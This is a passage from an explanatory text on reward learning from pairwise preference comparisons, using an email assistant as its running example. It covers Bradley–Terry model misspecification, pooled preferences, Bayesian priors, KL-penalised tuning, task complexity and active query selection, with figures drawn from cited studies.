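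One reply is that developers don't have to infer everything from behaviour, because they can supply assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call these assumptions normative. They note that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption that more often than not users pick the draft they prefer, and it already excludes the reversed email user.

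More detailed assumptions about how a user's choices reflect their preferences are harder to justify. Suppose the user looks at the drafts on a phone between meetings. They may pick short ones because they like short emails, or because people in a hurry choose whatever is quickest to read. Both explanations fit every answer, but they suggest different lengths for a condolence note. The developer could ask again when the user has more time, but treating the later answer as the true one is another assumption. People can also change their minds about which choice is rational. In a study by Slovic and Tversky that the paper cites, some participants did so after hearing an argument for the other side.

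Evidence about how someone reached a choice can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call instead of fold. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Knowing whether she expected to win would help distinguish these motives. Asking people which feature mattered most, as in the driving study, also provides evidence of their reasoning. But it relies on people reporting their reasons accurately, and in Wu's experiment many defended choices they hadn't made.

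The reply rules out the absurd explanations, but it makes the assistant's behavior depend partly on the developer's theory of human error, and that theory can be wrong.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Researchers can test a theory of how people answer if they already know what the people want. For this reason, Knox and colleagues gave their participants a goal. People recruited online learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. The participants then compared short stretches of driving. After the researchers removed participants who seemed not to understand the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

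The usual model assumes that people judge a stretch of behavior by the total reward collected along the way. Another model assumes that they judge it by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available. If every step costs $1, two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it have the same total reward. Only the regret model predicts that people will prefer the steps towards it.

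The regret model fitted the answers better than the outcome model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The regret model's average prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the outcome model, on a logarithmic scale where coin-flipping scores 0.69. This means the regret model assigned a typical answer a probability of about 57%, and the outcome model about 54%.

The choice of model also affected what a system could learn from few answers. Knox and colleagues split the data into small sets, trained on each, and checked how well the van drove. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often, although the difference at 18 wasn't statistically clear. With 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. The task suited learning from small sets because the reward function had only a handful of components. The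 participants also knew exactly what they were supposed to want, which people judging emails seldom do.

Whether the data is ambiguous can depend on which model of people's judgements is right. Under the outcome model, adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between fragments of equal length, but it can change the best plan. For example, the best plan is to arrive quickly if each step costs $1, but it may be never to arrive if each step earns $1. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people compare fragments of different lengths. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons between fragments of equal length are enough to determine the best behaviour.

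That also casts some doubt on the most favourable result for fragments. The result requires the user to judge a request to check a draft only as an interruption, ignoring the better email that follows. A user who can't help thinking ahead will answer a different question from the one the formula assumes.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers when its assumption fails

Developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not people's choices follow it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that, with unlimited data, the fit gives the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compared them. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer asked about as well as on what people prefer.

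Suppose the email user prefers draft A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is warmer, and C to A because it includes a new date, each 80% of the time. The model can't represent this circular preference. If the assistant asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the drafts equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, as though the user had no preferences. If it asks only about A against B and B against C, the model fits both answers exactly but predicts that the user will choose A over C 94% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. More answers about the same two pairs will make that prediction more precise without correcting it.

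Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model can represent the data if, for each request, the preferred and rejected texts come from two independent sources, such as a good writer and a bad one. A text's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among the preferred texts than among the rejected ones, much like the ratio in Pan and colleagues' analysis of direct preference optimisation. Pairs strongly violate this independence when the preferred text is an edited version of the rejected one, as happens when a developer treats the user's corrections as comparisons.

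In a simulation with 16 items, the team compared data that followed the Bradley–Terry model with data that didn't. After 128 comparisons, the fitted choice probabilities were off by 7 percentage points on average in the first case and 10 in the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 3 and 7 points. Much of the error in the second case came from wrongly assuming that the data followed the model, and more data can't remove that part.

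### Answers pooled from several people

Mixing people with different tastes can also break the Bradley–Terry model. Even if each group follows the model, their combined answers generally don't. As the example of the two pork tasters showed, pooling answers can nearly hide people's preferences. In some cases, the pooled percentages contain no evidence of separate groups, so a developer can't recover the groups from them.

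Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, give an example that works for any strength of preference. Suppose one draft contains a joke, another an apology, and the rest are plain. In one office, half the staff like both the joke and the apology, and the other half dislike both. In a second office, half like the joke and dislike the apology, and the other half like the apology and dislike the joke. If the likes and dislikes are all equally strong, every pair of drafts splits 50–50 in both offices. Even unlimited anonymous votes can't show the developer which office they came from, or rule out a third office where nobody cares.

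Such exact coincidences are rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that with two groups and at least five items, the exact percentages for all pairs almost always determine each group's scores and its share of the population. Four items would be too few because they give only six percentages for seven unknowns: three relative scores for each group, plus the mixing share. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns. The theorem covers only two groups and requires exact percentages. Near one of the rare coincidences, a developer would presumably need an enormous number of votes to tell apart two populations with almost the same percentages.

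The problem becomes much easier if the developer records who gave which answers. Suppose people choose a draft they like over a plain one 90% of the time, and a draft they dislike 10% of the time. Each person compares the joke with a plain draft, then the apology with a plain draft. In the first office, 82% of people will choose both the joke and the apology or reject both, compared with 18% in the second. Two answers each from a dozen people would usually be enough to tell the offices apart, whereas no number of anonymous votes would be enough.

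### From unlimited data to a hundred answers

Nearly all of these theorems assume unlimited data, so they describe only the ambiguity that more data can't remove. After five answers, the email user's reward function is also uncertain in many ways that more answers would resolve. Skalse and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much information datasets of different sizes contain.

Pukdee and colleagues provide part of an answer. They prove a lower limit on how often a fitted model will rank two new options correctly. For any threshold k, the limit has the form

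accuracy ≥ share of pairs whose rewards differ by at least k − (constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the new cases. The theorem doesn't give the constant a value, so the email user can't use it to predict what five answers will achieve.

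An experiment with real data suggests that connectivity matters. The team trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The next best, at 78%, was trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test and the smallest differences in reward. The other two datasets, which focus on safety, had larger differences in reward but much lower connectivity, and their models reached 74% and 75%. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and 10,000 pairs are far more than one user will supply.

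The formula also shows how the guarantee depends on assumptions when data is scarce. Suppose two of the reward functions that the system considers possible agree on every compared pair of business emails but disagree about condolence notes. Connectivity to condolence notes is then zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee about them. If the system assumes that only brevity and warmth matter, and that each matters as much in one kind of email as in any other, the same business pairs can give positive connectivity and some guarantee. In its basic form, however, the guarantee holds only if the user's real reward function is among those the system considers possible.

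## How a pretrained model's assumptions combine with a user's answers

Suppose the email assistant is choosing between two descriptions of its user. In the first, the user wants short business emails but warm, longer condolence notes. In the second, the user wants everything short, including condolence notes. The first preference is much more common, and the assistant's prior favours it by 90 to 1. The assistant then shows the user several pairs of condolence notes, and the user picks the short one every time.

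Bayes' rule determines how much each pick should change the odds of the unusual wish:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer under the unusual wish / chance of it under the common wish)

If answers are 90% reliable, a user with the unusual wish picks the short note 90% of the time, and a user with the common wish picks it 10% of the time. Each short pick therefore multiplies the odds of the unusual wish by 9. After one pick the common wish still leads by 10 to 1, and after two by 10 to 9. The third pick puts the unusual wish ahead by about 8 to 1. If the prior had favoured the common wish by a million to one, the unusual wish would have needed seven picks to move ahead.

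Common wishes therefore take fewer comparisons to specify than unusual ones. A user with the common wish gets the right condolence note without answering anything. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly as wishes become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the prior odds. Raising the odds against a wish from 90:1 to 1,000,000:1 adds only four comparisons.

A mistaken answer divides the odds by 9 and cancels one correct answer, so answers favoring the short notes must outnumber the others by three in one case and seven in the other. The table shows how this required lead depends on how reliable the answers are, with the average number of questions needed to reach it in brackets.

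| Reliability | Factor per answer | Lead needed at 90 to 1 | Lead needed at a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 (about 4 questions) | 7 (about 9) |
| 80% | 4 | 4 (about 7) | 10 (about 17) |
| 75% | 3 | 5 (10) | 13 (26) |

The limit of one bit per answer is an average, so a single answer can provide more, as with this ninefold change in the odds, which is about 3.2 bits of evidence. Before the first question, the assistant gives a short pick a probability of only 11%, so a short pick is surprising and changes the assistant's estimate a lot, while a warm pick would have changed it very little.

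The arithmetic assumes that every question separates the two wishes. The user's original five pairs don't, because either wish would lead the user to pick short replies to suppliers. The factor for each of those answers is 1, so the odds stay at 90 to 1 however many such pairs the user answers. The arithmetic also assumes that the user's mistakes are independent. If the user picked all three short notes because they were in a hurry, the second and third choices add little evidence to the first. A wish that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user answers.

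### Whether real systems update like this

Even a system that correctly applies Bayes' rule to a sensible prior can learn slowly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulates a platform that sends each user's prompts to whichever language model suits that user best. Its prior is the estimated spread of tastes in the population. In each round, the simulated user sees one response from the model that currently looks best for them and one from another model chosen at random, then picks one or rejects both. Before the user has answered anything, the platform chooses models for the average taste, and its responses beat those from always using Gemini 2.5 Pro 53% of the time. Ten comparisons close 29% of the gap between choosing for the average taste and knowing the user's own. Real users would probably be harder to learn about, because the simulated users choose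 by the same formula that the platform uses to interpret their choices.

That platform calculates its posterior explicitly. A language model that only reads the user's earlier choices in its prompt may not do anything equivalent. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with flight recommendations. A simulated user chose among three flights in each of five rounds, using the same hidden weights for departure time, duration, number of stops and price throughout. The researchers counted how often a model recommended the same flight as an ideal Bayesian system given the same answers.

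Without special training, Google's Gemma 2 9B agreed with the ideal system about a third of the time, roughly the same as guessing. A version trained on the user's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained to copy the ideal system's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Copying probably works better, even though the ideal system is sometimes wrong, because the user's true choice often depends on weights they haven't revealed yet, while the ideal system's recommendation depends only on what they have revealed. Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better without special training. But a model can have both the prior and the user's answers available and still not combine them properly.

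### Sixty-four weights and ten answers

With only two candidate wishes, the assistant could ask directly about the difference between them. A reward function with many weights can represent far more possible wishes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features and, under the prior, the weights are independent and all follow the same Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), centred on zero.

When the user compares two drafts, the answer depends on the weights only through one number, the difference in reward. That number is the weighted sum of the differences between the drafts' features. Each comparison therefore corresponds to one direction in the d-dimensional space of weights, and k comparisons span at most k directions. Any set of weights splits into a part u that lies within those directions and a part v at right angles to all of them. Because the prior has the same spread in every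 direction, u and v are independent, and Bayes' rule gives

P(u, v after the answers) ∝ P(answers given u) × P(u) × P(v)

The answers affect only the terms with u, so the posterior for v is the same as the prior for v, however reliable the answers are. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) proves that a linear model with k more weights than observations keeps its prior variance in k directions. It also proves an equivalent result for generalised linear models, which include the logistic formula in Bradley–Terry.

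With 64 weights and ten comparisons, at least 54 directions stay as they were. To see what the other ten are worth, suppose that the assistant somehow learned the user's weights along ten random directions exactly. On a new random pair, it would predict the user's choice correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√(10/64)) / π ≈ 63%

Reaching 75% accuracy on new pairs would take exact knowledge of 32 directions, and reaching 90% would take 58. A real answer gives much less than exact knowledge of a direction, because it shows only whether the reward difference is positive or negative. If the ten directions are at right angles to each other, ten correct answers give about 60% accuracy, and ten answers that are 90% reliable give about 58%.

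Maddox and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the number of weights. They found that trained neural networks also have many directions that the data leave undetermined, but changing the weights along these directions hardly affects the network's predictions, even on test inputs. The 54 untouched directions therefore do harm only if they affect what the assistant writes. In the linear example they do, because each one changes the reward of some future draft.

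### Priors that make some answers go further

An equal, independent prior is close to the worst case. Suppose instead that five of the 64 directions, such as overall brevity and overall warmth, account for 90% of the prior variance among users. Knowing those five exactly would let a model predict nearly 90% of new random choices, compared with 59% under the equal prior.

The user has still provided no evidence about the other 59 directions. The assistant can ignore them because its prior assigns them little importance for every user. If an unusual user cares a lot about one of them, the assistant will be just as confident but much less accurate.

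*Bayesian Analysis for Over-parameterized Linear Model via Effective Spectra* (2023) gives a mathematical guarantee for some linear models with more weights than observations. If the inputs vary in only a few dimensions, a Gaussian prior restricted to a matching set of directions lets the posterior converge on the true weights, although possibly slowly. The guarantee depends on having the right directions, which for email would have to come from pretraining, the developer or other users' comparisons.

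A prior can also let a user's answers about one kind of email inform the estimate of what they want in another. Suppose one weight measures how much the user values brevity in business email, and a second measures how much they value it in condolence notes. Each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the user's comparisons of business emails show that the first weight is exactly 2.

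| Prior correlation between the two weights | Best guess for condolence notes | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |

Given the same answers, the assistant writes a short condolence note with the first prior and a long one with the last. Different answers would have produced different notes, so the user influenced both. But the correlation in the prior determined the direction of that influence, and the business pairs provide no evidence about that correlation.

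Leaving a feature out of a model amounts to a prior that fixes its weight at zero. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this can worsen predictions in a driving simulation. The starting model had four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons chosen for them and then 75 standard ones for testing. The researchers used 70 of each driver's first 100 answers to train a small neural network that added a fifth feature. This improved predictions on the test pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The drivers whom the four features already described well gained least. For the others, more answers under the original model would only have refined the weights on an incomplete set of features.

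### Reward tuning as prior times evidence

Language models don't come with a list of weights and a bell curve. Their prior takes the form of probabilities for texts, and developers often combine it with preferences through reinforcement learning. Training raises the expected reward of the model's outputs while a penalty limits how far their probabilities drift from those of the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the model that strikes the best balance between the two:

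new probability of a text = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the scaled reward as the evidence. The earlier formula for direct preference optimisation has the same form, with the logarithm of its frequency ratio as the reward.

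Suppose the base model writes a warm condolence note 99 times as often as a terse one, and the reward model scores the terse one 2 points higher. With β at 1, the reward multiplies the odds of a terse note by e², or about 7.4, so warm notes are still about 13 times as likely. With β at 0.4, it multiplies the odds by about 148, and terse notes become about 1.5 times as likely as warm ones. If two texts have the same reward, their relative odds don't change, so the tuned model keeps the base model's odds for any distinction that the comparisons didn't teach the reward model.

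Without the penalty, the best solution is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be wrong even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people want a language model to keep some variety. They say the penalty keeps tuned models fluent and varied.

The comparison with Bayes' rule holds only partly for a single user. The prior in the odds example was about what the user wants, whereas a base model's probabilities are about which texts are likely to come next, and a text can be common without being what this person would choose. The formula also treats a reward function learned from five answers the same as one learned from five million, whereas full Bayesian updating would give less weight to weaker evidence. The developer can compensate by raising β or keeping the learned rewards small, but the formula doesn't determine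 by how much. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings and that reward models are imperfect proxies for what people want.

The same formula can be reversed to find the reward that would turn any one model into another, which is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Christian and colleagues used this to express the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward. For their question about the greatest thing ever, that reward was highest for "Freedom" and very low for "Love". Switching base models can therefore have the same effect as adding a reward that the user never expressed.

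### How much information adapting a model takes

If pretraining supplies most of what a task requires, a developer should be able to specify the rest briefly. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a strong form of this idea, holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. Supporters have pointed out that a thousand examples can teach a pretrained model to follow instructions well. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training.

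To replace the vague terms in this debate, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. They also define it for programs that can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them toward the length. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

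No procedure can compute the shortest length in general, so the researchers searched for short programs, whose lengths are upper limits on it. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained a small set of additional weights, or compressed training examples that the program unpacked and used to train the model. The researchers found no practical way to estimate the length without a model. Including the model in the program always gives an upper limit, but a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights adds 112 billion bits.

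Given a pretrained model, the programs were often short. Unmodified, SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of roughly 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

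Those short programs don't always reach the best score the researchers could get. SmolLM3 kept improving at mathematics until its programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Before post-training, the further training that developers apply before release, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best score on following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included the training data for both tasks. The effect of pretraining is clearer. Olmo3-7B's best mathematics result was 1.1% starting from random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

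### Why kilobytes and answers are different currencies

Ten error-free answers carry at most ten bits, and ten answers that are 90% reliable carry about five. A 151-kilobyte program contains 1.2 million bits. Program length and the information in a user's answers are different quantities, so the program's size doesn't imply that a user would need to answer 1.2 million questions or more to adapt a model.

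Program length doesn't include the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew their mathematics examples from a collection of 395,000 and tried many settings to see which programs scored best. A user's answers, by contrast, are evidence used in the search. An instruction such as "keep everything under 80 words" is short, but it might take many comparisons to establish that the limit is 80 words and applies to everything. Conversely, a few answers can pick out a long program that a developer has already written, as with the 1,024 ready-made user profiles.

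The targets differ too. A mathematics problem has a correct answer that everyone can check, so the researchers could tell when a program was good enough. Nobody has such a test for this user's intent, which is why the comparisons are needed.

The two measures are still connected, because an ideal code describes something of probability p in log₂(1/p) bits. If the prior assigns the user's real wish a probability of one in 1,024, the wish has a ten-bit description. Ten error-free answers could then identify it if each question split the remaining probability in half. A wish with a probability of one in a million would take about 20 such answers. In practice, a choice between two drafts of an email will rarely split the probability that evenly. A good pretrained model can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers a user must give, but only for wishes to which it assigns a reasonable probability.

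### Pointing at a concept the model already has

Some researchers take this idea further and argue that, with a good enough model, specifying what people want mostly means identifying something the model has already learned. The debate is about human values in general and AI systems much more powerful than an email assistant, but the problem has the same structure.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) observes that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it would predict everything they do. The hard part, on this account, is finding the values in the simulation so that someone could use it to pursue them. Some concepts seem easier to find in neural networks. Networks trained on images, for example, often represent "tree" by a single unit or direction. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction,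 a summary of the details that matter for predicting things far away. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

If pretrained models do learn a simple representation of human values, human feedback might only have to select it. But the data would have to be good enough to single out human values, and not so good that the system learns how people produce the data instead. Wentworth was unsure that any amount of data meets both conditions, and put the chance of success at 10–20% even if the simple representation exists. For the email user, the two candidates are "what this user wants" and "what this user picks on a phone between meetings". A few answers fit both, so the assistant goes with whichever its prior favours. Many answers might favour the second, because it predicts the user's hurried choices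 better, and more comparisons would then lead the assistant away from the user's intent.

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that language models had already made part of the problem of specifying human values easier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long stressed that human values are complex and that it would be hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett argues that people could simply ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and that its judgements came close to an ordinary person's. One commenter summarized this as a program that calls GPT and asks it what is good, which takes very few bits, and Barnett accepted the summary. This is the same idea as measuring task complexity without counting the bits needed to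 describe the model.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had never doubted that a very capable system could predict human judgements. The difficulty, he said, was getting the system to pursue human values, and their complexity made that harder. Another commenter objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short program, and doesn't solve the problem either. Barnett had claimed only that GPT-4 gives people a usable function for judging outcomes, not that it cares about human values, so much of the disagreement is about which problem MIRI originally described. Another participant asked how anyone could know that language models predict human preferences without having them, since that is a claim about their inner workings.

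The flight experiment shows, in a small, measurable way, that a model can represent what a user wants and still recommend something else. Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple statistical models to read estimates of the user's weights from the networks' internal activity. In the version trained on the user's true choices, those estimates contained information that the model's recommendations didn't use. The version trained to copy the ideal system used its estimates about as well as it could. When the researchers transferred that version's estimates into the other model, the other model's recommendations improved but didn't catch up. In this simple task, training closed much of the gap between what a model represented and what it recommended.

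Another reply to Barnett is that a better model of the world makes every concept easier to point to, including the wrong ones. Identifying the right concept depends on how much easier it is to point to than its rivals. Suppose that "what this user wants" takes 20 bits to describe and "what this user picks on a phone" takes 15. The prior then favours the second by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If a better model shortens both descriptions by 10 bits, the odds are still 32 to 1. Two answers at 90% reliability would reverse those odds, but only if the user gives them in a setting where the two descriptions predict different choices, such as at a desk with time to read both drafts.

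## Experiments on choosing which comparison to ask next

The email user's five pairs came from whichever emails needed writing that week, and none was a condolence note. An assistant could instead use active query selection, choosing each comparison based on earlier answers so that the next answer is as informative as possible. In theory, chosen questions can far outperform random ones, as with the 100 items on a map, but that calculation assumed the goal was an exact ranking and the user never erred.

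Most systems that choose their questions model the reward function as a weighted sum of features. They keep a large sample of the weights that could explain the answers so far, and use it to score the pairs they might ask about next. They differ mainly in how they calculate that score.

### Three ways to pick a pair

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a rule called volume removal. If the user never makes a mistake, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line or plane. The system can't know the answer in advance, so it scores each pair by the answer that would rule out less, then asks about the pair with the highest score, which ideally cuts the remaining region in half.

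If users sometimes make mistakes, an answer only makes some weights less probable. For each set of weights in its sample, the system calculates the chance that a user with those weights would pick draft A, then averages these chances. If the average is 70%, an answer of A removes 30% of the total probability and an answer of B removes 70%. The pair's score is the smaller figure, 30%.

A pair of drafts reaches the maximum score of 50% whenever its average is 50%. This happens when the possible users split evenly into two groups with firm, opposite preferences, but also when the drafts are so alike that every possible user would choose at random. The table shows three pairs for a system that assigns equal probability to four descriptions of the user.

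| Pair of drafts | Chance of picking A under each description | Volume removed, at worst | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Different, with opinion split evenly | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Different, with opinion split three to one | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 30% | 0.41 bits |

Under volume removal, the nearly identical pair ties for first and beats the last pair, even though the user's answer would give the system no information. Two copies of the same draft always get the top score, while two different drafts rarely do because they rarely split the possible users exactly in half. A system that searches thoroughly for the best pair can therefore ask the user to compare drafts they can't tell apart.

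The last column gives the score under another rule, maximum mutual information. It measures how much an answer will reduce the system's uncertainty about the weights, on average:

score = H(average chance of picking A) − average of H(chance of picking A)

H is the binary entropy used earlier to measure the effect of noisy answers. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two terms separately. The first is high when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is high when the answer would be close to a coin toss even if the system knew the user's weights. For the nearly identical drafts, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is zero. For the last pair, they are 0.88 and 0.47 bits. The rule favours questions whose answers are hard for the system to predict but easy for the user to give. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions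 from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) adopts this rule because earlier work by Biyik and others found cases where volume removal fails and got consistently better results with mutual information.

Both rules try to learn the weights, but finding one good email for a user doesn't require exact weights. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which picks one response from a fixed set by repeatedly asking the user to compare the current favourite with its strongest remaining rival. The favourite is the response with the highest score under the best estimate of the weights. The rival is the response that could beat the favourite by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. UserAlign stops and returns the favourite once no response could beat it by more than a set margin.

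Suppose we know from earlier answers that the user values warmth between one and two times as much as brevity, and our best estimate is 1.4. The assistant has three drafts.

| Draft | Brevity | Warmth | Score if warmth counts once | Score at 1.4 times | Score if warmth counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9.2 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Draft A is the favourite. Draft B could beat it by 1 point, if warmth counts twice as much as brevity, but draft C loses to A throughout the range of possible weights. The assistant asks the user to choose between A and B. If the user picks A, warmth must count for less than 1.5 times as much as brevity, and A is the best draft everywhere in that range. If the user picks B, warmth must count for more than 1.5 times as much, and B is the best draft everywhere in that range. Either answer settles which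 draft to send, but it leaves only a rough estimate of the weight on warmth, which could matter for the next email.

### How many answers robots needed

The best-known early experiment, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used no hand-written features. It trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. A person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in less than an hour, while a neural network learned the reward from those choices. The system asked about the pairs on which several separately trained copies of that network disagreed most. This is a crude substitute for calculating expected information, and in some of the paper's tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

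Sadigh and colleagues needed far less data per task because they gave the system a handful of driving features in advance, so it only had to learn their weights. But the system was slow because it designed two drives from scratch for every question. Biyik and colleagues timed this approach at 36 seconds per question in a driving simulator and 146 seconds in a swimming task. They cut the time to about three seconds by choosing questions in batches of ten from 500,000 prepared pairs.

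A system that asks questions in batches of ten must choose all ten before it receives any answers. The ten pairs with the highest individual scores are often nearly identical, so after one answer the other nine add little information. Biyik and colleagues therefore looked for batches that were varied as well as informative. In simulations, taking the ten highest-scoring pairs performed worst of the six methods they compared.

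They also ran a study with ten people who had never used the simulators. Each person answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about a robot that tosses an object towards one of two baskets. The driving reward had four features: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other car. After about 70 answers, the driving the system planned looked safe and sensible to the researchers, while the tossing task took about 100 answers.

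Everyone was told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and most people's learned weights were similar. Of the two people who differed, one would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and the other treated some collisions as near misses. In the tossing task, where people could choose their own target, the learned preferences fell into four groups. The study had no comparison group that answered random questions, so it shows that the method works with real people but not how much choosing the questions contributed. The study also used volume removal, while the simulations in the same paper used mutual information.

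Seventy answers is a lot for learning four weights. The lower limit on error that Canal and colleagues proved would allow 20 perfect answers to shrink the error in four dimensions to 1/32 of its starting value. Much of the difference probably comes from human mistakes, the use of ready-made pairs, and choosing questions in batches of ten. An assistant that had to learn more than four weights about its user's taste in email would need even more answers, unless it started with a better prior.

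### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A system that already has some evidence about a user can use it to decide what to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from a person's demonstrations before it asks any questions. Someone showing the robot how to carry a cup of coffee may avoid a laptop but pay no attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. An ordinary Bayesian system would infer that the person doesn't care about the distance to the bystander, and would then waste its first few questions correcting that unjustified inference.

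The researchers instead sort the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they missed, and those that don't matter for the task, using a language model to estimate which are irrelevant. They keep what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, assume nothing about the missed ones, and set the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. The mutual information rule then automatically selects questions about the missed features, because those are the uncertain ones.

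In simulations that began with ten demonstrations, this prior did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In this task, the system also learned faster with the corrected prior than when it kept the old prior and aimed its questions at the missed features.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task in a study. The corrected prior and a short explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier to answer with the explanation. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers told everyone what the robot ought to do and gave the system the correct list of missed features.

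Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations where the user judged each pair only by the feature in the explanation, learning was fast at first but later stalled or even went backwards, because the answers no longer showed how that feature should trade off against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. If an email assistant asked its user to compare two condolence notes for warmth alone, it would soon learn that the user likes warmth, but not how much extra length the user would accept for it.

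### Building a pair to order

If none of the available pairs is very informative, a system can make a new one. Nadagouda and colleagues place the user and the items on a map, as Jamieson and Nowak did, and calculate where the two options in an ideal pair would lie. The options should be on opposite sides of the best estimate of the user's location, in the direction where that estimate is least certain. This leaves open how far apart they should be.

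In the usual noise model on such maps, answers become more reliable as the options move apart. Nadagouda and colleagues assume instead that people judge options less precisely when the options are further from what they want. At a moderate noise setting of 0.5, if two drafts are 1 and 2 units from the user's ideal, their formula gives an 81% chance that the user picks the closer one. If the drafts are 10 and 11 units away, the chance is only 57%, whereas the usual model would treat this second choice as easier than the first. Their rule therefore picks options that are neither very similar nor very different. This is plausible for email, since a user may have no useful opinion about which of two bad drafts is worse. But Nadagouda and colleagues didn't measure whether people answer this way.

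In tests on artificial data and on tuning a simulated robot's controller, the constructed pairs worked at least as well as the best pairs from an existing set. The only human data came from one person, picked at random from a collection of preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. For this test, the system had to use existing pairs close to the ideal one. It predicted the person's choices about as well as a method that scored every available pair, and it selected pairs much faster.

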